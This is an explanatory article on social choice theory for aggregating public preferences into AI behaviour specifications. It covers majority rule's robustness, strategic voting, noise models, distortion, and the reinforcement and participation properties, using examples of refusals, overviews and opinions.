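Three rankings are enough to prove that no other rule can work well where majority rule cycles. Suppose a rule works well on a domain that contains the rankings RNO, NOR and ORN, and that the population is divided into eleven equal groups, one of which prefers R to O while the other ten prefer O to R. The rule must pick R or O. If it picks O, the one group loses to the ten, and by anonymity and neutrality the same holds whichever groups and options are involved.

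Now the first group ranks the options RNO, the second NOR and the other nine ORN. R can't win, because by independence it would then also win against O alone, and only one group prefers R to O. N can't win either, since only the second group prefers N to R. So O wins, and it must still win when R is removed. But the first two groups both prefer N to O, so two groups have lost to nine.

Moving the third group from ORN to NOR shows, by the same argument, that three groups lose to eight. Repeating this step eventually shows that ten groups lose to one, which contradicts the starting result that one group loses to ten. If the rule had let the single group win at the start, the same steps would end with ten groups beating one, which is also a contradiction. The example uses eleven groups because ten could split into an exact tie. Three ordinary rankings are enough to produce these contradictions,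 so the problem Arrow's theorem describes can arise without unusual profiles.

For the converse, suppose a rule sometimes lets a minority win a contest between two options, picking N when 45% prefer N to R and 55% prefer R to N. In another population, 45% rank the options ONR (O first, then N, then R), 10% rank them ORN and 45% rank them RON. N can't win, because everyone prefers O to it. R can't win, because it loses to N even though 55% prefer R. O can't win either, because neutrality requires the rule to treat all options alike, so O loses to R with the same 55% support, and the rule produces no winner. Majority rule picks O, and it never cycles on this domain, meaning any mix of these three rankings, because none of them puts N first. The full proof takes more steps because a rule might satisfy the axioms on some domains and not on others.

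### When the existing specification is the default

Neutrality requires a rule to treat all options alike, which developers often don't want. OpenAI, for instance, is less willing to accept changes to the higher levels of its Model Spec, so the existing text has an advantage over any proposal. In the working paper *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (1998, revised 2003), Dasgupta and Maskin drop neutrality. They keep Pareto, anonymity and Arrow's form of independence, and require a ranking without cycles. They also require the rule to break exact ties in a consistent order.

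Under the modified conditions, unanimity rule with an order of precedence replaces majority rule. The developer puts the options in a fixed order and starts with the first as the status quo. At each step, the next option replaces the status quo only if everyone prefers it. If any rule satisfies the modified conditions on a domain, unanimity rule with a suitable order does too.

The order used in unanimity rule has to suit the population. Suppose refusal is the existing policy and the order is R, N, O. If half the people hold NOR and half hold ORN, R stays ahead of N and N stays ahead of O, because in each case some people prefer the earlier option. But everyone prefers O to R, so O is placed ahead of R and the results form a cycle. With the order R, O, N, unanimity rule gives a coherent ranking for every mix of people who hold RNO, NOR or ORN, including the target population for which majority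 rule gave none.

Unanimity rule keeps the refusal in the new population, even though 65% would rather have an opinion. It would keep the refusal in the source population too, where 55% prefer the overview. Among millions of users, a single person who likes the existing policy best can keep it in place. The outcome therefore mostly stays the same when the population changes, and the newcomers inherit whatever policy the first population, or the company, happened to write.

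This is a reason to use the word "robust" carefully. The theorem is about coherence and the chosen axioms, and it doesn't show that the result matches what the target population wants. A company may have good reasons to demand broad agreement before it changes its specification, such as the harm mistakes could do or the need for predictable behaviour, but it should defend the default on its merits. Even the US Constitution, which Dasgupta and Maskin mention as a text its framers deliberately made hard to change, can be amended without unanimity.

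### When participants answer strategically

The results so far assume that people answer honestly. In the 2020 paper, Dasgupta and Maskin add strategy-proofness, which means that no group of people can get a result they all prefer by misreporting their preferences. They prove that majority rule satisfies this condition and the other axioms on every domain without a Condorcet cycle, and that any rule that satisfies them all on some domain must be majority rule on that domain. This is stronger than the 2008 result, which allowed other rules to work well on some domains. The 2020 result still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can coordinate their answers.

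In the earlier population, where 55% hold RNO and 45% hold NOR, N wins under the Borda score, but the 55% can prevent this by claiming to hold RON. If they all do, R gets 1.10 points, O gets 1.00 and N drops to 0.90. The people running an online survey could not tell that nobody in this population really holds RON. Under majority rule the 55% have nothing to gain by lying, since they get R by answering honestly.

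When voters can submit any ranking, false rankings can also produce a majority-rule cycle that the true ones don't contain. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore extend majority rule so that, when there is a cycle, it chooses at random from the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. Nobody then gains by lying, as long as the true preferences come from a domain without cycles.

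Strategy-proofness also rules out scores and grades. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a voter who thinks one candidate deserves 8 out of 10 and the other 7. The voter can help the first candidate most by reporting 10 and 1. Participants in OpenAI's study, who rated criteria from −10 to 10, could have exaggerated in the same way. They had little at stake, so they may well have answered honestly. People would have more reason to exaggerate if they knew their answers would govern a system used by hundreds of millions, and organised groups would presumably be the first to notice this.

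### What the argument for majority rule leaves open

The theorems compare rules by the domains on which they satisfy the axioms. They don't measure how badly each rule fails on other domains, or how likely a given domain is. For the target population, majority rule gives no answer, while the Borda score gives one that some people will find acceptable. A developer who has to ship a product may prefer an imperfect answer to none.

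Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a rule can agree with majority rule wherever there is no cycle and do something else where there is one. Such a rule works well on every domain where majority rule does. So a developer could use majority rule and switch to the Borda score when there is a cycle, without losing any of the robustness that the theorems establish. The theorems support picking the Condorcet winner if there is one, but give no basis for choosing a fallback rule.

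The axioms are also open to dispute. Dasgupta and Maskin show what follows from giving up each one:

| Axiom given up | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Pareto | Minority rule, which picks the option that fewer people prefer, is as robust as majority rule |
| Anonymity | A dictatorship meets the remaining axioms for every population |
| Neutrality | Unanimity rule with an order of precedence becomes the most robust |
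| Independence | The Borda score and plurality rule meet the remaining axioms for every population |
| Generic decisiveness | Rules that require a larger majority, such as two thirds, are as robust as majority rule |

They concede that some axioms fit elections better than other choices. When a society chooses a health care plan, for example, people might think it right to give more weight to citizens with low incomes, which violates anonymity.

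Independence is the most important axiom here, because without it the Borda score never fails, however much the population changes. Maskin, who helped prove the theorems favouring majority rule, now argues that independence is too strict. People usually justify it as a way to prevent vote splitting, in which two similar candidates divide their supporters and a third wins. But it also prevents a rule from using any evidence of how strongly people feel.

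His example is, with different labels, the population in which 55% hold RNO and 45% hold NOR. The people with NOR place O between N and R, which suggests that they strongly prefer N to R, while those with RNO may see little difference between the two. Suppose a person would get 10, 6 and 0 units of satisfaction from the three options, but we don't know which option gives which amount. If the person ranks O between N and R, the gap between N and R is 10. If O ranks above both, the gap is 6, and if it ranks below both, the gap is 4. The gap is also largest with O in between for any other three amounts, so on average, people who rank an option between two others see a bigger difference between those two.

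Maskin therefore proposes a modified independence condition. The collective order of two options must stay the same as long as each person keeps those two in the same order, with the same number of other options between them. Plurality rule still violates this condition, so the condition still protects against vote splitting. Maskin proves that the Borda score is the only rule that satisfies it for every profile, along with anonymity, neutrality and three mild requirements. First, moving an option up in someone's ranking must not hurt it and must break a tie in its favour. Second, if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also come first when the groups merge. Third, the collective ranking must not jump when the shares of the population holding each ranking change very slightly.

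The target population, with its cycle, is an especially good case for the Borda score. Everyone there who prefers R to O ranks N in between, and everyone who prefers O to R ranks nothing in between, so we can tell the gap between the two options from how someone orders them. The same is true of the other pairs, so on this domain the Borda score satisfies even Arrow's original condition. It still violates Nash's version, because O wins once N is removed. This should concern a developer who expects to add and remove answers, though it might not matter to one with a fixed list.

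Maskin's defence relies on an inference about gaps, which assumes that, before anyone knows the options, each is equally likely to be the one a person values most or least. This is reasonable for a country that chooses its voting method decades ahead. It is less reasonable for a survey whose designers write the candidate responses, since they may have written one option to fall between two others. A bigger gap on average also doesn't mean a bigger gap for the particular people who hold NOR.

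Other researchers have tested how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy the modified condition, anonymity, neutrality and several other standard requirements, yet are far from the Borda score. Maskin notes that one of these rules violates only the requirement about merging groups, so the theorem depends on that requirement more than its mildness suggests. Maskin also assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite populations by adding an axiom that limits the effect of a small change in preferences.

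Weakening Arrow's independence condition can also lead to rules other than Borda. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a weaker condition called Coherent IIA. Together with five axioms that many familiar voting methods satisfy, it singles out one method of deciding when one candidate defeats another. The choice of rule therefore depends heavily on which condition replaces Arrow's.

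### How often cycles occur

If cycles are rare in practice, the case for majority rule is strong, because it would nearly always produce an answer. A useful benchmark is a population in which each person is independently and equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. Three such people can submit 216 profiles, of which 12, or about 6%, produce a cycle. In a very large population the figure approaches 9%, and it rises with the number of options.

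Real elections seem to do much better than this benchmark. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) write that a wealth of evidence indicates Condorcet winners nearly always exist in actual elections. They cite Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), who found almost no trace of a cycle in the American Psychological Association's presidential elections.

However, comparisons of AI responses may cycle more often than elections do. Candidates for office tend to line up from left to right, which prevents cycles. The three answers to a political question may line up too. But two explanations of a medical diagnosis can differ in length, warmth, caution and accuracy, and people who weigh these qualities differently may not share a single scale. Voters also learn about candidates over months of public debate, whereas a survey participant may spend a minute on each prompt.

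If participants rank the same responses, as they did for OpenAI, developers can check for cycles by counting the majority for each pair. With only ten people per prompt, though, chance alone can produce a cycle or hide one. If each participant compares only two responses, developers can still find cycles, but they can't tell which rankings people hold, and so can't tell how close the population is to a cycle. A reward model's scores never show a cycle, even if the raters' majorities form one, because any set of numbers can be ordered from highest to lowest.

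## Does a rule survive a wrong assumption about error or strength of preference?

The old rule may give a new population a poor result even if that population's rankings rule out cycles. Many rules make sense only if people disagree for a particular reason or care about the outcome to a particular degree, and vote counts rarely show whether either condition holds.

### Disagreement as error

Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two views of voting in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first appeared in 2005). On the first view, people want different things, and voting is a way to find the compromise that serves them best overall. On the second, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a fallible estimate of which ones. Condorcet treated votes as estimates in the eighteenth century.

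If votes are estimates of a correct answer, choosing a voting rule is a statistical problem. A noise model gives the probability of each vote for each possible correct answer. A maximum likelihood estimator then picks the answer under which the observed votes are most probable.

Condorcet's own noise model now usually bears the name of Mallows. It assumes a single true ranking. A voter compares every pair of options and gets each pair right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairs that the ranking gets wrong. Suppose that the true ranking of the refusal (R), the overview (N) and the opinion (O) is RNO, and that p is 2/3, so φ is 1/2:

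| Pairs wrong | Rankings | Probability of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | RNO | 38.1% |
| 1 | NRO, RON | 19.0% |
| 2 | NOR, ORN | 9.5% |
| 3 | ONR | 4.8% |

The maximum likelihood estimator for this model is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgments. OpenAI's automated procedure follows much the same principle, and both favour RNO for the earlier group of five. If we take the model literally, the two people in that group who hold NOR each made two mistakes.

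The Borda score is an estimator too, but for a different kind of voter error. Conitzer and Sandholm show this for every rule that awards points by position. In their model, a voter puts the truly best option in a given place with probability proportional to 2 to the power of the points for that place. With three options, a voter puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Multiplying these probabilities across voters adds up the points in the exponent. In the group of five, R has 6 points and N has 7, so the votes are twice as probable if N is best as if R is best. The two models give different answers for the same five people because they describe different kinds of mistakes.

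Some common rules are not estimators for any noise model of this type. The probability of two independent batches of votes is the product of their separate probabilities, so an outcome that best explains each batch must also best explain the two together. Conitzer and Sandholm use this as a test. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, fails the test as a way to find a winner. If six voters rank three options BAC, four rank them ABC and three rank them CAB, C drops out and A beats B by seven to six. A also wins in a second batch with B and C swapped. But when the two batches are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A drops out first.

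Single transferable vote is an estimator of the whole ranking. Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, is an estimator of neither the winner nor the ranking, and the same is true of three other well-known rules. These results assume that votes are independent given the true winner or ranking. Without that assumption, every rule is an estimator for some noise model, so the label means little when participants discuss the question before they vote.

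### How many votes it takes

A rule can still find the truth without being the best estimator of it. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) study rules that return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one without a cycle, including the Kemeny rule and Copeland's rule. They show that, under Mallows' model, the number of votes these rules need to recover the true ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. At 95% confidence, their bound on the votes needed rises less than threefold when the number of options goes from four to 400. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

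Plurality rule needs exponentially many votes to recover a whole ranking, because it must distinguish options that hardly anyone ranks first. If φ is 1/2 and there are twenty options, the worst one comes first in about one vote in a million. The Borda score uses every position, and the number of votes it needs grows at most roughly with the square of the number of options. Plurality rule does much better if the developer wants only the best option. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work in which it comes close to the best possible rule for finding a single correct answer.

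A change of population can matter here even if the truth stays the same. The number of votes that guarantees a given confidence is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a voter gets a pair right. Suppose p is 2/3 in the source population but 0.55 in the target population, where people read the options in a second language. The developer then needs about eleven times as many votes for the same guarantee.

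### The most common ranking

Nobody knows in advance what kind of mistakes a new population will make, so Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, in *Modal Ranking*, look for a rule that recovers the truth under every reasonable kind of noise, given enough votes. They find that only modal ranking does this within a large family that contains most of the prominent rules. Modal ranking returns whichever complete ranking the most people submitted.

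Noise is "reasonable" in their sense if, under some measure of distance between rankings, people are more likely to submit a ranking the closer it is to the truth. The true ranking is then the one people are most likely to submit, so it is also the most common one in a large enough sample.

This condition is weak enough that a majority can be wrong about a pair of options. In the earlier example, 45% of the population hold RNO, 20% hold NRO and 35% hold ONR. Modal ranking returns RNO, although 55% prefer N to R. For any profile with a single most common ranking, their proof constructs a distance and a noise model that make this ranking the truth and produce the profile's exact proportions. So even under reasonable noise, a rule that always follows the majority can put a pair of options in the wrong order.

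Modal ranking counts only exact matches, so it needs a huge number of votes. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, and if ten people rank them, the most common ranking may have only two supporters. Ten responses can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. If opinions were spread evenly over these rankings, a thousand participants would probably submit a thousand different ones, and the rule would give no guidance.

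### When there is no correct answer

Caragiannis and colleagues have crowdsourcing in mind, where workers estimate something objective. They acknowledge that the idea of noise is questionable in political elections because opinions are subjective. The same objection applies when people want different things from an AI. In the population above, modal ranking would choose the option favored by the largest group with identical views, even though most people prefer the overview to that option. That choice makes sense if the other 55% are mistaken, but not if they have different values.

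Treating differences in values as error also produces false confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer R to N and p is 2/3. These votes are 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable if R is truly better than if N is. In a target population that divides 40 to 60, the same calculation favours N by a million to one. Two such results would almost never occur together if both surveys measured one truth with this kind of noise, so the two publics more likely want different things. Collecting more votes from each would only make the contradictory conclusions look more certain.

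Complete rankings allow another check on whether disagreement is noise. Under Mallows' model, a ranking with one wrong pair is always more common in a large sample than one with two. But in the earlier population with a cycle (35% RNO, 33% NOR, 32% ORN), the Kemeny rule returns RNO. If that ranking is correct, the other 65% each made exactly two mistakes and nobody made one. A developer who sees this pattern should stop treating disagreement as noise.

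Some parts of a specification do have correct answers, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine, and someone may believe that moral questions have them too. Even then, the framework requires people to make their mistakes independently. People who grew up with the same false belief will tend to repeat it, however many of them the developer asks.

### The same vote with different stakes

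A developer who rejects the idea of a correct answer still relies on assumptions. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, a 2023 paper, restates a theorem that a rule maximises total utility for some utility function if and only if it is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. The points in the Borda score, for instance, can express either how likely a mistake is or how much satisfaction a person gets from an option. Under the second reading, each step down a ranking reduces everyone's satisfaction by the same amount, which may be false in a new population.

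Consider two responses, y and y′, and two populations. In one of them, 60% prefer y by 0.1 units of satisfaction and 40% prefer y′ by 0.9. In the other, 60% prefer y by 0.9 and 40% prefer y′ by 0.1. If everyone votes honestly, y wins by 60 to 40 in both. The average gain from choosing y over y′ is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30

in the first population, and

0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.50

in the second. No rule that sees only the votes can tell these populations apart, and asking more people doesn't help.

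Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose in this way. It is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare of the rule's choice, across all strengths of preference that fit the votes. This ratio can be infinite unless we limit those strengths, so suppose each person has one unit of satisfaction to divide between y and y′. Choosing y does worst when the 60% who prefer it are nearly indifferent, with about half a unit on each response, and the other 40% put everything on y′. Average welfare is then about 0.3 for y and 0.7 for y′, a ratio of about 2.3. By the same reasoning, the worst-case ratio for choosing y′ is 4. Following the majority is therefore safer, though it could still lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

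### Utilities or distances

Researchers mostly limit strengths of preference in one of two ways. The utilitarian approach scales each person's utilities to add up to one, as in the example just given. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains that this is necessary because multiplying one person's utilities by a thousand leaves their ranking unchanged, so rankings can't put different people on a common scale. The scaling treats people equally in one sense, but it assumes that someone who cares deeply about how an AI behaves has no more at stake than someone who hardly cares.

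The metric approach treats people and options as points in a space and dislike as distance. Metric distortion compares the total distance from people to the chosen option with the lowest achievable total. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If two people both love response A and one of them also loves B, the other cannot be far from B. A new group could break this assumption if its members agree with everyone else about A but find B blasphemous.

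Shah uses two voters to show the limits of any rule under the metric approach. One prefers a to b, the other prefers b to a, and the two options are one unit apart. If the first voter is at a and the second is halfway between the options, the average distance is 0.25 to a and 0.75 to b. But the same votes are possible with the positions mirrored, which would make b the better option. A rule that always picks the same option for the same votes can therefore produce an average distance three times that of the best option, while a coin toss has an expected distance of 0.5, or twice the best.

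The two approaches can judge the same result very differently. Suppose three equal groups each want the assistant to endorse their own party, and all of them put a balanced overview second. The overview beats every endorsement by two to one, so both Copeland's rule and the Borda score select it. If people care only about seeing their own party endorsed, the overview has zero welfare and utilitarian distortion is infinite. If their preferences behave like distances, the overview's total distance is at most twice that of any endorsement. This is because people in the first group can be far from the overview only if people in that group or the others are also far from the first party's endorsement.

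Plurality rule has the opposite problem. With m options, its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the people, each of whom gets welfare of at least 1/m from it. Average welfare is therefore at least 1/m², compared with a maximum of 1, so distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule can guarantee distortion of a lower order. But under the metric approach, plurality's distortion is 2m − 1, while other rules can keep it at 3 however many options there are.

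### Rules for both cases

Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, point out that it can be hard to tell in advance whether preferences behave like distances, even for voters choosing between politicians. They show that the earlier rules with the best order of distortion under one approach do badly under the other, and design two rules that do well under both. In the table, m is the number of options, n is the number of participants, ε is a small number the designer chooses, and "about" leaves out constant factors.

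| Rule | Utilitarian distortion | Metric distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality rule | About m² | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland's rule | No limit | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | At least about n/m | 3 |
| Random Dictatorship | About m^1.5 | Just under 3 |
| Stable Lottery Rule | About √m | No limit |
| Pruned Plurality Veto (new) | About m² | At most 9 + ε |
| Truncated Harmonic (new) | About √m, times a logarithm | At most 3 + ε |

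Under Plurality Veto, everyone gives a token to their favourite option. People then take turns removing a token from the option they like least among those that still have one, and the last option with a token wins. The rule's worst-case utilitarian performance declines as more people vote, which is a drawback for a procedure meant to include more people over time. Pruned Plurality Veto first drops options with very few first places, so the winner is always the favourite of a reasonable number of people. Pruning adds little to the distance between voters and the winner, because most people's favourites survive.

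The other new rule, Truncated Harmonic, usually returns the Plurality Veto winner. Occasionally it returns an option that a randomly chosen participant ranks higher, and this small amount of randomness is enough to lower utilitarian distortion to nearly the order of √m. The Stable Lottery Rule gives every option some chance, including one that everyone ranks last, so its metric distortion has no upper limit.

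These results describe what happens as the number of options grows. With four responses, plurality rule guarantees a distortion of at most 16 and a metric distortion of at most 7. Pruned Plurality Veto with ε = 1 guarantees only 112 and 10, so plurality rule has the better proven bound on both measures. With 275 statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI, plurality rule's metric distortion is 549, while the pruned rule still guarantees 10. All of these figures describe the worst case, not how likely it is.

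The guarantees also depend on complete rankings. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that if participants rank only a few favourites, in general no rule can match the best achievable order of distortion under both approaches. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, a 2025 paper, finds that when people value each option by a weighted sum of its features, distortion under any deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of features.

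Later work has mostly improved the metric bounds for rules that use chance. The best guarantee fell from 2.753 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2026. Shah lowers it to 2.1441, close to the limit of about 2.1126 that no rule can beat. Shah obtained the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and then verified them. The result covers only the metric approach. For guarantees under both approaches at once, Shah still cites the 2023 rules. An assistant could follow a rule that uses chance by answering differently in different conversations, though users might find that hard to accept.

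### When noise reveals strength

The results so far assume that people report their preferences without error. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that people have different preferences and that each person makes mistakes about their own, more often when they value two options almost equally. The probability that a person picks y over y′ is 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is how much more they value y than y′ and β measures how consistently people answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

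Votes then reflect how strongly people prefer a response. In the two populations from the 60 to 40 example, with β set to 5, someone who prefers a response by 0.9 picks it 99% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. y now gets 38% of the vote in the first population and 74% in the second, so the majority vote picks the right response in both.

This changes which rules look good. Alipour and Goyal assume utilities between 0 and 1 and a very large number of voters, and prove that Copeland's rule and the Borda score both have distortion of at most

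β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

however many options there are. At β = 5 this is about 5.1, whereas without noise neither rule has any limit. Plurality rule does badly. With 275 options and the same β, its worst case is at least about 73. Plurality Veto and its pruned version also get worse as options are added, but so slowly that their proven minimum for 275 options, 4.7, is still below the guarantee for Copeland's rule. With four responses, none of these minimums would worry anyone.

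The bound rises with β, so a population that answers more consistently gets a weaker guarantee. This is because perfectly consistent people vote the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

The larger risk is that consistency differs between groups, which the model does not allow for. Suppose newcomers have a β of 1 because they find the survey confusing. Those who prefer a response by 0.9 now pick it only 71% of the time, the same rate as established users who prefer it by 0.18, so the rule would treat a strong preference as a weak one. Asking the same question twice would not distinguish the two groups, since confusion and weak preference produce the same inconsistency. Directly asking people how much they value an option gives separate evidence, and Shah cites results in which a few such questions per person sharply reduce utilitarian distortion if people answer them accurately.

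## What happens when new groups join or two publics are merged?

A developer that has surveyed one country and wants to cover a second can keep the two results separate, or pool all the answers and apply the aggregation rule again. Under many voting rules, the pooled result might not be the overview (N) even if Americans and Indians each choose it separately. Under some rules, a person can also get a worse result by taking part than by staying out.

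### What a rule should do when the public grows

A rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever two groups deciding separately share any winners, the merged group chooses exactly those shared winners. Without this property, the specification can depend on how the developer divides people into publics. For example, two national samples could each choose an overview, while the same 2,000 people pooled into one international sample could choose a refusal.

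A rule satisfies participation if nobody gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away. Surveys are voluntary, so people who work out that answering would hurt them can decline to answer, and the developer would see only a lower response rate.

Homogeneity means that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result. A sample of 1,000 can only stand in for a country of millions if the result depends on the share of people who hold each view, not on how many there are. Most familiar voting rules have this property, but a formula designed for a particular survey may not. In the earlier example from Hitzig and colleagues' full rubric, a ready-made criterion with sixteen raters had a weight of 12, and a criterion written by one person had 10. If every participant is duplicated, the ready-made criterion rises only to about 14.3 because of the fourth root in the formula, while the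 written one appears twice, with a combined weight of 20 unless someone merges the copies. A larger survey could therefore shift influence towards people who write their own criteria, even if opinions stay the same.

Researchers have started to apply such properties to AI. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) proposes a version of reinforcement, called consistency, for models that learn from human feedback. Bachmann and colleagues want to treat a deployed AI system as a voting rule and test its behaviour for the same properties. Testing for reinforcement would presumably mean training three systems, one on each public's answers and one on both.

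### Rules that add up points

Scoring rules, such as the Borda score and plurality rule, award a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. They satisfy reinforcement because an option's combined score is the sum of its scores in the two countries. If N has the most points in both countries, it has the most in total, and any option that ties with N overall must have tied with it in both.

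Hardly any rules other than scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) credits Smith with introducing the property and Young with adopting it, and both used it in the 1970s to characterise scoring rules. *Optimal Voting* (2026) gives Young's version for rules that choose winners. A rule that treats all people alike and all options alike is a scoring rule if and only if it satisfies reinforcement and continuity. Continuity means that a large enough group outweighs any small one, which can at most break the large group's ties. Without the continuity requirement, the only other rules that qualify are those that use further scoring rules to break ties.

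Dasgupta and Maskin's theorems favour majority rule, partly because they require the winning option to still win when other options are removed. Young's theorem is about changes in who votes, and it favours the rules that did worst at meeting that requirement.

Scoring rules also mean that the developer doesn't have to decide how to weight two countries that both choose N, because N wins under any weights. If the countries choose differently, reinforcement doesn't determine the result. Suppose 90% of one country rank the options RNO and 10% NRO, while 90% of another rank them ONR and 10% NOR. The first country chooses a refusal (R) and the second an opinion (O). If they are merged in equal numbers, N wins under both majority rule and the Borda score, although neither country chose it. N looks like a sensible compromise, and this result violates none of the properties above.

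The drawback of scoring rules is that they can reject a majority favourite, whatever points they assign. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives an example with eleven people. With the labels used here, four hold RNO, three NOR, two NRO and two ORN. R beats both N and O by six to five. But N has five first places and two last places, while R has four first places and three last places, and each has four second places. N's lead over R is therefore the points for a first place minus the points for a last place. N wins under every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last and never gives more for a lower place than for a higher one.

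### Nine people and a lost winner

Majority-based rules, such as Copeland's rule and the Kemeny rule, always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. No rule of this kind satisfies reinforcement. This can be shown by a short proof using an example with only nine voters, which Brandt, Dong and Peters attribute to Keyvan Kardel.

Six people have already answered, two each with NOR, ORN and RNO. Three more then join, two with ONR and one with NOR.

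| Contest | First six | Three newcomers | All nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N against O | N wins 4–2 | O wins 2–1 | N wins 5–4 |
| N against R | R wins 4–2 | N wins 3–0 | N wins 5–4 |
| O against R | O wins 4–2 | O wins 3–0 | O wins 7–2 |

Among the first six, the three options are perfectly tied. Each comes first twice, second twice and last twice, and each wins one contest and loses one by the same margin. A rule that treats all options alike must declare all three winners. The newcomers choose O, which beats both rivals among them. O is the only option that wins in both groups, so reinforcement requires the nine to choose O alone. But N beats both rivals among the nine, so a majority-based rule must choose N. A rule that broke the first group's tie in favour of N or R would not avoid this conflict, because the same proof works with different newcomers.

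The Borda score chooses O for the nine, with 11 points against 10 for N and 6 for R. The first six give every option 6 points, so the newcomers decide the Borda result. But the first six still affect the head-to-head result between N and O. N leads O by two votes among them and trails by one among the newcomers, so N beats O among all nine.

Brandt, Dong and Peters also looked for the smallest number of people at which the conflict is unavoidable. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. With three options, the smallest number is eight, but their only human-readable proof of this assumes that the rule also treats all people alike. If the rule must treat all people alike and all options alike, five people are enough.

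The conflict can also arise without a perfect tie, which is unlikely in a large survey. In the earlier population with a cycle, 35% hold RNO, 33% NOR and 32% ORN, and the Kemeny rule picks R. Suppose an equally large public joins, of whom 52% hold RON and 48% ORN. R is the Condorcet winner among them, so each public separately gets a refusal. In the merged population, O beats R with 56.5% and N with 66%, so every majority-based rule now picks the opinion. This happens whenever the newcomers make up between about 27% and 88% of the merged population. The Borda score picks R in each public and in the merged population, even though 56.5% of the merged population prefer O to R.

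This can happen only if at least one of the two publics lacks a Condorcet winner. If R beats every rival in both countries, it also beats every rival in the merged population, because its majorities add up. A developer can check this with a table of head-to-head results for each country. If both tables show the same Condorcet winner, that option will still win after the merger under any majority-based rule. The failure should therefore be rare wherever cycles are rare.

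### Rankings merge better than winners

The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement when it returns a whole ranking instead of a winner. It picks the ranking that matches the most pairwise judgments, and the number of matches adds up across groups just as points do. A ranking that is the best match in two countries is therefore also the best match when they merge. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) recounts that Young and Levenglick proved Kemeny is the only majority-based rule that returns rankings, treats all options alike, and satisfies reinforcement.

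The nine people show how a rule can satisfy reinforcement for rankings but violate it for winners. Among the first six, the rankings NOR, ORN and RNO match equally well, with 10 of 18 judgments each. Among the newcomers, ONR matches best, with 8 of 9. The two groups share no best ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not constrain the merged result. They do share a winner, O, which is at the top of both ORN and ONR. For all nine people, however, the Kemeny rule returns NOR, with 17 of 27 matches against 16 for ONR, and O drops to second place.

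Whether this is good enough depends on what kind of result the developer needs. A specification that puts principles in order of priority requires a ranking, a rule about how to answer questions on the voting age requires a winner, and a constitution requires a set of statements. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* extends the theory of scoring rules to choosing sets.

### When taking part backfires

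Scoring rules also satisfy participation, as long as they break ties in a fixed order. Someone who prefers N to R and answers honestly never gives R more points than N, so taking part can't cause R to overtake N.

Majority-based rules can also satisfy participation if there are only three options. Hervé Moulin showed that maximin, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, does so if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters prove that, with three options, every majority-based rule that satisfies both homogeneity and participation always picks from among maximin's winners.

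With four options the problem becomes unavoidable. Moulin proved in 1988 that every majority-based rule violates participation for some electorate if there are at least four options and 25 people. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced this to twelve people and showed that the number cannot go any lower. Particular rules fail sooner:

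| Rule | Options | Smallest number of people at which participation must fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any majority-based rule | 4 | 12 |
| Maximin, however it breaks ties | 4 | 7 |
| The Kemeny rule, however it breaks ties | 4 | 4 |

As an example of the Kemeny case, suppose the assistant has a fourth way to handle the voting-age question, which is to ask what the user wants to know (Q). Four people rank the options RNOQ, NOQR, OQRN and QRNO. These four rankings tie for the best match to the group's judgments, so the rule needs a tie-break. If the tie-break picks N, the person who holds OQRN gets her last choice. If she had stayed away, the best match for the other three would have been RNOQ, with 12 of their 18 judgments, and R would have won, which she prefers to N. The four rankings are symmetric, so whichever option the tie-break picks, the person who ranks it last would have done better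 by staying away.

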